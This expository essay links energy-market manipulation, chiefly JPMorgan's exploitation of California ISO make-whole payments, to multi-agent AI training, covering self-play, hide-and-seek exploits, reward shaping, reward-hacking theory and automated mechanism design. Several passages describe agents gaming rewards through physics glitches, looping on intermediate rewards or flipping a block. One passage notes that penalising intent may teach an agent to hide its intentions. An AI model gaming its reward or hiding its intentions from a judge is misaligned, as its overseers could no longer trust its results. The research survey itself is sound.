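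In August 2005, Congress banned anyone from using a "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with the wholesale trades that FERC regulates. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006) put the ban into force, using the wording of the existing rule against securities fraud. FERC has to show that a company intentionally or recklessly used a fraudulent scheme or misled others in connection with a regulated trade, but not that anyone lost money. Fraud includes any action whose purpose is "impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market".

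All four kinds of correction in spectrum auctions changed the game before it was played again. The general ban on manipulation instead lets a regulator judge participants' conduct afterwards, without changing the game.

### JPMorgan's power plants

When JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas-fired plants in Southern California, for which it paid about $170 million a year in rent. Their power usually cost more to produce than the market price. In 2010 JPMorgan rented two similar units at Huntington Beach, partly to gain experience, and they lost money for eight months. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how JPMorgan then made them profitable.

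The strategy relied on *make-whole payments*. A running plant has a minimum output, and the market price may not cover the cost of producing it. The ISO therefore topped up the market revenue of any plant it told to run to the price the owner had bid. Owners could bid up to twice the estimated cost of their minimum output.

One Huntington Beach unit had a minimum output of 91 MW and a maximum of about 225 MW. Running it at the minimum cost about $4,100 an hour. JPMorgan asked for $8,199, or about $90 per MWh, when market prices averaged $30 to $35. It offered the other 134 MW at −$30 per MWh, the lowest bid allowed, meaning it would pay the ISO to take the energy. Together, the two bids came to $4,179 for 225 MWh, or less than $19 per MWh, so the ISO's software treated the unit as cheap. JPMorgan did not have to pay the $30, because the ISO bought all accepted energy at the market price.

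On the day itself, JPMorgan bid to buy back the extra energy at slightly more than the market price, and the ISO often told the unit to run at its minimum. The formula for the make-whole payment included a factor for how much of the extra energy the unit had delivered, which was now zero. As a result, the −$30 bids no longer reduced the payment much, and the ISO no longer deducted the market revenue earned on the minimum output.

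If the market price was $33 per MWh, the 91 MWh earned $3,003, and the ISO should have added $5,196 to bring the total to $8,199. With a factor of zero, JPMorgan could collect the full $8,199 on top of the $3,003, for a total of $11,202 in an hour that cost it $4,100.

| | One unit, September 22, 2010 | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
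| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Loss at market prices | $34,605 | $7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

In October 2010, the traders sent executives a "blue sky" estimate that all the California plants could earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion this way by 2018.

The ISO was partly at fault. The factor came from its manual and was not in the rules FERC had approved. California ISO (2011) conceded that using it in this calculation was an error, which the bidding then made worse. California ISO's *Technical Bulletin 2011-04-01* (2011) put the difference in payments at about $32 million over seven months.

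### Twelve strategies

The ISO asked FERC for a rule change in March 2011, and JPMorgan began a new strategy in April. This one relied on the software planning one day at a time and on plants being unable to change their output instantly. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of the day, so the software scheduled its plants at high output until midnight. JPMorgan then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day. The plants needed those two hours to reduce their output, and the ISO had to pay $999 for the energy they produced in that time, although the market price was about $12.

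In June the ISO proposed further changes, which FERC (2011) described as a way to prevent "further variations of the same bidding practices". JPMorgan bid according to its costs for eight months, then tried another variation in March 2012. Some of its plants had to run for at least 24 hours once they started. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last three hours of a day, and the ISO often kept the plants running for 21 hours of the next day and paid twice their estimated cost.

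JPMorgan also tried this kind of bidding in the Midwest. In October 2010, a plant in Michigan was selected to run for the last four hours of a day. JPMorgan then raised the plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to 20 and its price for most of the next day to $1,000. If a human operator had not intervened, JPMorgan would have received about $2.5 million for burning $123,000 worth of gas. The false running time was the only breach of a specific bidding rule that FERC's staff identified.

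FERC counted twelve strategies in all, ten of which began while its staff were investigating. Grid operators had to ask for five rule changes in 2011 and 2012. In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, so no court ruled on whether its bids were manipulation.

### Specific rules and general standards

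| | Specific rule | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The designer must find and describe each exploit, but applying the rule is cheap | Writing it is cheap, but each case needs an investigation |
| Predictability | Participants can check a move in advance | Participants must predict how a regulator will judge their purpose |
| Unforeseen strategies | Misses them | Can reach them |
| Legitimate play | Blocks a move for honest participants too | Can spare honest participants, but may punish them if the regulator misreads their purpose |

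FERC's main argument for a general standard is that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". A regulator that could punish only what it had listed could not punish a new kind of manipulation when it first appeared. The JPMorgan case supports this, since most of the twelve strategies broke no specific bidding rule.

But the ban had been in force since 2006, and it did not deter JPMorgan. If the $125 million was JPMorgan's whole gain, a company expecting the same $410 million settlement would still profit on average as long as its chance of getting caught was below about 30% (125 ÷ 410). Enforcing the ban was also slower than changing the rules. FERC opened its formal investigation in August 2011 and settled almost two years later, while each rule change took effect from about the day the grid operator asked for it. FERC sued the trader Houlian Chen under the same ban in 2015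 and did not settle until October 2021. According to a legal update on Mondaq, he and two funds gave up $600,000 and paid no penalty.

Energy companies objected from the beginning that they could not know what the ban covered. FirstEnergy called it vague and overly broad, and others asked for a list of examples or a way to get a ruling before trading. FERC replied that courts had rejected the same complaint about the securities rule and that decades of cases would guide traders. It named some forbidden practices, such as creating artificial congestion, and promised to presume that conduct was legal if its approved rules explicitly contemplated it. The requirement of intent or recklessness also protects traders who make honest mistakes. When companies were still complaining years later, FERC's chairman, Norman Bay, pointed to the 2006 document and said the agency had provided "a lot of clarity",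 as *Top US energy regulator defends market manipulation probes* reports.

This reply works better for Death Star, where the schedules described a delivery that never happened, than for JPMorgan's first strategy. Both prices in JPMorgan's strategy were within the ISO's limits, and the software calculated the payment as the ISO had programmed it. FERC's staff argued that the bids were deceptive because they "falsely appeared economic" to that software. A trader could answer that a bid is an offer, not a claim about costs. The case for manipulation therefore depends largely on JPMorgan's purpose. FERC's staff concluded that JPMorgan expected to lose money at market prices and bid only to trigger the extra payments. The traders did not mention those payments when the ISO's monitors asked them to explain their bids.

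In AI training, the counterpart of this ban would be a judge, a person or another model, that penalizes play against the purpose of the game. The judge would have to see the whole sequence of moves, because JPMorgan's individual bids in California were all within the permitted range. It would also have to see which rule produced each part of the reward and what happened outside the scoring program's records. Finally, it would need evidence of what the agent knew and intended, although penalizing an agent on that evidence may teach it to hide its intentions, as a later section discusses.

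## Self-play and the exploits it found, 1994 to 2019

Market designers usually regard unforeseen strategies as a problem, but the researchers who first trained AI agents against each other hoped for them. An agent that practices alone stops improving once it has solved its task, and somebody then has to write a harder one. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "problem problem".

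They illustrate it with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, makes the rules only slightly longer, but people have studied the resulting game for thousands of years.

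### Opponents as a source of tasks

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that guides an agent's learning. Leibo and colleagues use *autocurriculum* for a series that agents create for one another. Whenever one agent improves its strategy, the other has to find a new response, which gives the first a new problem. In self-play the opponent is about as good as the learner, so the task is rarely hopeless or trivial.

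In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the behavior of simulated creatures by having them compete for control of a cube. Around the same time, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program that learned by playing itself. After more than a million games, its moves rivaled those of the best human players, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. DeepMind's Go programs followed two decades later.

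Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, applied self-play to simulated bodies that have to keep their balance. In one game, a wrestler received 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw, both lost 1,000, so they could not profit from leaving each other alone, the simplest form of tacit collusion. The agents learned moves that the researchers had not written rewards for. Some wrestlers learned to charge, others learned to step aside at the edge of the ring, and the kicker in a penalty shootout learned to move quickly from side to side near the ball to fool the defender.

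But competition does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so agents can cycle through the same strategies forever. The same can happen in a more complex game if agents forget how to beat strategies that their opponents gave up long ago. Bansal and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing opponents. Human-shaped wrestlers that always trained against the latest version won only 25% of their matches against the other groups. Those that trained against random opponents from the more recent half of the training history won 63%. Four-legged wrestlers did best with opponents drawn from the whole history. A trainer can choose each agent's rivals from past versions, whereas a government running an auction can only try to attract suitable bidders.

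### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

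After that, each hider received 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Nobody received anything for touching a box or a ramp. The agents nevertheless went through six stages:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | about 25 million |
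| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and climb in | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | about 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | about 458 million |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. A seeker brought a box to the ramp, walked up, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena. This worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was standing on the floor, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too.

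The researchers had to watch games and track how far the agents moved the objects to identify these stages, because the rewards alone would not have revealed them. One team's gain was the other's loss, so a flat score could mean that both sides were improving or that neither was. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they discovered the defense against surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

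The number of stages also depended on how much the arena varied from game to game. With randomly placed walls, all six appeared even when each team had one agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, the larger teams reached only four stages and teams of one reached two. In some of these one-agent runs, the hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields. Agents also failed to reach the fourth stage in the time allowed when each policy update used a quarter as much experience.

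A designer who tested these rules in an arena without walls, or who stopped after 300 million games, would not have seen box surfing. The results of Ünver's comparison of matching algorithms also depended on the length of training.

### Exploits or progress

Some of the agents' other discoveries were less welcome. The technology site Packt Hub lists three that OpenAI reported:

- Hiders occasionally took a box and kept running, far beyond the play area.
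- Hiders used flaws in the simulation of contact between objects to force ramps out of the arena.
- Seekers found that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Baker and colleagues discouraged agents from running away by deducting 10 points from any that went too far outside an 18-meter square. That was ten times what a hider could earn in a step. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost points for taking an object outside. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the study that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. The paper suggests looking for ways to generate environments without such flaws, and the next section covers programs that generate environments automatically.

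A variant of the game shows that a penalty may achieve little when agents have another route to the reward. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. The seekers gained 3 points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost 3. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and walled them in with long boxes.

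After the preparation phase, hiders also lost points for being close to a wall. The researchers had added this penalty to keep the hiders near the food, but it made the trap less convenient. When the researchers removed the penalty, the hiders discovered the trap in half the time. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders still discovered the trap, but it took them twice as long, and they learned to stand in the middle and push the seekers into the corner with a long box.

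Box surfing is harder to classify. Like the launches off the wall, it exploited a quirk in the physics, and Baker and colleagues include it in their paper's list of exploited inaccuracies. But they also count it as the fifth stage of progress. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it but found it exciting. They had not decided in advance whether riding a box should count as good play, just as the FCC had not decided what companies could do with the last three digits of a bid.

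*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places such surprises on a spectrum. At one end is Move 37, which astonished experts and helped DeepMind's AlphaGo win a game against the champion Lee Sedol. At the other end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

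Whether box surfing is a problem depends on what the agent is for. OpenAI wanted to see whether competition would produce complex strategies, and moving a box while standing on it was one. If OpenAI had wanted to train a robot to move real boxes, surfing would have been useless, because it is physically impossible.

### What the agents could do elsewhere

Bansal and colleagues tested whether one of their wrestling agents could use its skills outside the game. They exposed it to simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. In the weakest wind, it stayed up and in the ring for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

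Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks, with mixed results. They compared them with untrained agents and with agents that had learned by exploring for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: placing boxes on marked sites, locking boxes in a hidden order, and locking a box and returning to the starting point. They did slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight.

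The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in millions of games, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the building skills were too entangled with the rest of the policy to be reused. Winning through an impressive strategy is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a general skill.

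In October 2026, *AgentGarten* repeated the game with an AI model that already had general knowledge from pretraining. One agent hid and another sought. They saw only images of the arena and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, each side reviewed its mistakes and wrote lessons in a "playbook" for the next round. The hider built a shelter by the fourth round, within 20 games, and the seeker used a ramp to climb over walls by the tenth, within 50 games.

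According to the report, this is not directly comparable with the 25 million and 100 million games of 2019, because the new agents started with knowledge of what walls and ramps were for. They may also have started with knowledge of common loopholes, and if so, a designer can no longer count on millions of harmless games before the first exploit. But the playbooks are written in words and code, so a designer can read what the agents have learned.

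### Bonuses that leave the best strategy unchanged

OpenAI deliberately changed which strategies were worthwhile by penalizing agents for leaving the arena. But trainers often want only to speed up learning. A beginner that cannot stand will never win a wrestling match by accident, so it has no wins to learn from. Trainers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

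Bansal and colleagues rewarded their wrestlers at every step for standing up and staying near the center of the ring, then gradually reduced this bonus to zero over roughly the first tenth of training. Agents that kept the bonus learned to stand and move to the center but not to fight, and they lost to agents whose bonus had ended. Agents in other work have also collected intermediate rewards without completing the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course kept circling to hit the same ones instead of finishing the race.

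In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses avoid this. The trainer first gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising that state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives this bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the bonus is the gain in potential, and an agent that goes back to its earlier state loses the same amount.

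Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a cyclist on a short road. Suppose there are four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between positions costs 1 point, the final move to the goal earns 100, and γ is 1. One possible bonus is 3 points for every move forward between positions. Another is based on potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, so the cyclist gains 3 points for going forward and loses 3 for going back. These are the total rewards:

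| Route | No bonus | 3 points for each move forward | Bonus based on potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back and forward again on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, every detour earns a point, so the cyclist scores highest by never arriving. The potential-based bonus keeps the original loss of 2 points per detour.

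The general proof rests on the same cancellation. Over a whole game, the potential added on entering each state is subtracted again on leaving it, even when later rewards are discounted. What remains depends only on where the game starts and ends. If every final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence this amount, so the ranking of its policies stays the same. (The goal's potential of 9 does no harm in the example because there is no discounting and only one place to finish.)

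The result carries over to games with several learning agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved that the equilibria stay the same if each agent's bonus comes from a potential, even if the agents have different potentials. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had published this in 2011. Lu and colleagues also showed that any other bonus that depends only on the old and new states will change the equilibria of at least one game.

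The potential must not depend on what the other agents do. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of rewarding agents for one another's success in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Defecting is a dominant strategy. If each agent instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does, so cooperating is dominant. A trainer may well want this change, but it replaces the original game instead of helping the agents learn it faster.

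Even a safe bonus can affect which of several equilibria the agents reach, because it changes what they try first. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a paper on training groups of agents to follow specifications, notes that such shaping can make performance better or worse.

Potential-based shaping also cannot remove an exploit. If the best policy under the original reward is to run off with a box, that is still the best policy after shaping. OpenAI's 10-point penalty could remove the exploit because it was not potential-based. An agent that came back did not recover the points.

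### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Trainers often have to replace the reward they care about with a *proxy*, a simpler reward that a program can calculate. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and an agent that improves on the proxy can never get worse on the true reward.

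Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen, the one room the proxy ignores, is never worth more than a room it counts.

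This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Average rewards change smoothly with the probabilities, so if the proxy treats two policies as equal and the true reward does not, a small change in the probabilities can make the proxy favor the worse one. Considering only policies that already score well by the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

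Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction. If they differ only in how often they clean the attic, for example, any reward either ranks them by that frequency, ranks them in reverse or scores them all equally.

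Skalse and colleagues' result resembles Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem on voting, where truthful rules become possible once some preferences are ruled out. Here the trainer has to rule out some policies. Skalse and colleagues recommend either doing this or limiting how hard training optimizes the proxy.

They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no agent is likely to stumble on that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test, under which reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving.

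Both definitions require a true reward to compare with the proxy, but the hide-and-seek researchers never wrote one down. Their program rewarded agents only for who could see whom, and by that measure box surfing was good play.

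## Letting algorithms write and test the rules, 2002 to 2026

If a designer can write down what counts as a good outcome, a computer can search for rules that produce it. Ünver's genetic algorithms searched for strategies under matching rules that people had written. Since 2002, computer scientists have also used programs to search for the rules themselves, treating each price, tax rate or wall as a variable to adjust.

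### A divorce settled by computer

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002) proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each situation. A designer who faces only a short list of possible preferences can sometimes do better than the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem suggests.

*Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's doctoral thesis, gives a tiny example. A divorcing couple own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband or the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse cares about it a little (with probability 0.8) or a lot (0.2), and the arbitrator doesn't know which. These are the values to either spouse:

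| | Gets it | Joint ownership | Other spouse gets it | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cares a little** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| **Cares a lot** | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

The arbitrator asks both spouses how much they care. The unknowns are the probabilities of the four outcomes for each of the four pairs of answers. The computer chooses them to maximize the couple's expected total value, on the condition that neither spouse gains by lying. Let V(x, y) be the expected value to a husband who cares a little if he answers x and his wife answers y. For him, the condition is:

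0.8 × V(little, little) + 0.2 × V(little, lot) ≥ 0.8 × V(lot, little) + 0.2 × V(lot, lot)

A husband who cares a lot needs a similar condition, and so does each type of wife. Together, these conditions make honesty an equilibrium. To make honesty a dominant strategy, each condition has to hold separately for each answer the other spouse might give.

The objective and the conditions only add up multiples of the unknown probabilities, so standard software for linear programming can find the best mechanism quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem becomes much harder if the arbitrator may not use chance. It is then NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The software found these rules for the divorce:

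| Requirements | Best rules | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
| No chance, honesty dominant | The husband always gets the painting | 21.6 |
| No chance, honesty an equilibrium | Joint ownership if both care a little, the spouse who cares more gets it if they differ, and it burns if both care a lot | 32.5 |
| Chance allowed, honesty an equilibrium | As above, but a lottery picks the owner if both care a little, and the painting burns only 45% of the time if both care a lot | 35.1 |
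| Payments allowed, no chance, honesty dominant | The wife gets it and pays 2 if she cares a lot, otherwise the husband gets it | 36.9 |

Burning the painting gives the spouses a reason to answer honestly. Under the second set of rules, a husband who cares a little expects 0.8 from an honest answer. If he claimed to care a lot, he would usually get the painting, but it would burn if his wife made the same claim, so he would expect −0.4. If the arbitrator gave him the painting in that case instead, lying would be worth 2 to him. The first set of rules is also odd, because it takes no account of the wife. The chapter explains that the software's objective did not include fairness.

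The method also rediscovered Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction, according to *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*. But the number of unknowns grows very quickly. With two bidders, three items and five possible values for each item, the program has about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million conditions, and took 69 hours to solve.

### Auctions learned by neural networks

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, replaced the list of unknowns with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. In their system, RegretNet, one network turns the bids into each bidder's chance of getting each item, and another sets the payments. Training adjusts both to raise revenue. Nothing in their structure makes honesty the best strategy, so training also has to reduce *regret*, the most that a bidder could gain by lying while the other bids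 stay the same:

regret = average of (profit from the best possible bid − profit from an honest bid)

Anna values a painting at $10, and Ben bids $7 in a first-price auction. An honest bid would earn Anna nothing, while a bid just above $7 would earn her almost $3, so her regret is $3. Under the second-price rule, her regret is zero. An auction is truthful if every bidder's regret is zero for all possible values.

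Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws 128 random sets of bidders' values.
2. For each bidder in each set, it looks for a profitable lie by adjusting the bid 25 times in whichever direction raises the bidder's profit.
3. It changes the two networks to increase revenue and to make those lies less profitable.
4. After every 100 rounds, it raises the penalty on regret in proportion to the regret that remains.

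Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on a single bidder and two items, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The best truthful auction earns 0.550 on average, and RegretNet's auction earned 0.554. It beat the optimum only because it was not quite truthful, with an average regret below 0.001. With two bidders and two items, where nobody knew the best auction, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier design. The case with three items took about nine hours instead of 69.

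A small average regret is weaker than truthfulness. If one bidder in a thousand could gain 0.5 by lying, the average would be only 0.0005. As *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out, researchers can also only measure the regret of such an auction by experiment. Dütting and colleagues started their search for lies from 1,000 random bids in each case, but a more profitable lie may exist elsewhere. An agent with millions of attempts may well find a gain of 0.001 that a person might not bother to look for. The revenue figures also assume that everyone bids honestly, and the regret counts only lies by one bidder at a time, so it doesn't cover bidders who learn to bid low together, which is the subject of the next section.

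*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) closed this gap for auctions of a single item. Its network decides only who wins. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, as in Vickrey's auction, and if raising a winning bid never makes it lose. A solver checks the second condition for every possible combination of bids. If it finds a violation, the researchers train the network further on that case. If violations remain, they raise the price at which the bidder wins until there are none.

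In their main comparison, revenue averaged 0.26% below an upper limit that truthful auctions generally cannot reach. A version of RegretNet that they made truthful in the same way was 2.7% below that limit. But the solver can handle only very small networks, so the method does not yet cover the auctions of many different items for which Dütting and colleagues built RegretNet.

### Taxes and taxpayers that learn together

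When honesty is a dominant strategy, the designer can predict what participants will do. A government that sets taxes can't rely on this, because people change how much they work in response. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) therefore trained simulated taxpayers and a simulated government at the same time.

Four or ten agents live in a simulated world where they gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with the work it does. Another agent, the planner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the program divides the revenue equally. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare. In some runs this is equality times total income, and in others it is the sum of the agents' rewards, weighted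 towards the poorest.

Training has an inner level, where the agents adjust their work and trade to the current taxes, and an outer level, where the planner adjusts the taxes to the agents' behavior. Each tax change alters what the agents should do next. This makes training unstable, because agents that face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues introduced the cost of work gradually, then exposed the agents to random taxes. The planner began to optimize the taxes only after about 30 million steps.

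They first tried the method in an economy where 100 workers each make a single decision. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best taxes in such an economy in 2001, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In the larger world, the planner did better than Saez's formula by these amounts:

| Measure of welfare | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' rewards, weighted towards the poorest | over 8% | over 2% |
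| Equality times total income | over 12% | over 8.6% |

It also outperformed both a schedule based on US federal income tax and no tax. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and reduced the income of the poorest agents.

High earners also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins in a year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. Agents did not do this under the US-style schedule, where rates rise with income. The planner's schedule was more vulnerable to this strategy because it taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily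 and charged lower rates just above and below. It lost revenue as a result but still collected the most overall. Agents could not hide income, because the simulation had no action for that.

### Rules chosen by vote

The choice of welfare measure affected which taxes looked best. Saez's formula always beat the US-style schedule on the weighted sum of rewards, but often lost to it on equality times income. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues avoided choosing a welfare measure by training a mechanism to win votes (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

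Their game has four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decide how much to put in a common fund, which grows by 60%, and the mechanism divides it. Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute everything, while the richer one contributes 5 of 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three existing rules would divide it as follows, and the last column shows how often people preferred the AI's rule in the experiment:

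| Existing rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. These virtual players tended to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a mechanism to win as many of these votes as possible. New groups of four people played under this mechanism and one of the existing rules, then voted on which to play again. Each rule's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

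The AI's rule resembled the third one in the table, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It also won 62.4% of votes against people who had spent about an hour practicing how to divide the fund. But when the richer player had five times as much as the others, it won only 47.4% of votes against the third rule, a result statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

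Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism trained to win votes may sacrifice a minority, and they suggest adding protections to the objective. They did not test whether people would accept the rule if they knew a program had designed it. Players learned how each rule worked only by playing under it.

### Levels that are hard but solvable

The hide-and-seek arena varied at random, so many games may have been too easy or too hard to teach the agents much. A trainer may instead want a program to design the world in which agents compete. *Unsupervised environment design*, one of the methods covered in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), trains a generator to choose the levels.

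In 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced a version called PAIRED. The generator's reward is again a kind of regret, this time the difference between the best possible score on a level and the student's score. Since nobody knows the best possible score, PAIRED trains a second agent on the same levels and uses its score as an estimate. Three mazes show the effect:

| Maze | Second agent's score | Student's score | Regret |
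|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, winding path | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

PAIRED's generator gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve, whereas a generator rewarded for the student's failures would wall off the goal. It also gets no reward for a maze the student has mastered, so it does best with the winding path until the student catches up, and then has to build a new maze. PAIRED trains the generator to raise regret so that the student always has something to learn, unlike RegretNet, which is trained to lower regret so that bidders have nothing to gain by lying.

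In a two-player game, a level's difficulty also depends on the opponent. A racing opponent that corners well may be hard to beat only on a winding track. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a separate collection of levels on which the student had high regret. The collections are separate because the opponent with the highest average regret and the level with the highest average regret did not necessarily form the hardest pair. As training went on, MAESTRO chose laser-tag arenas with more walls and racetracks with more sharp turns.

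These methods train competence at whatever the reward measures. If the second agent in hide-and-seek discovered box surfing before the student did, arenas with a ramp and an unlocked box would have high regret, and the generator would produce more of them until the student could surf too. The planner in the tax simulation has its own objective, separate from the taxpayers' rewards, but PAIRED's generator has only the agents' scores, so it cannot distinguish a useful skill from an exploit.

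### Predicted equilibria and language models

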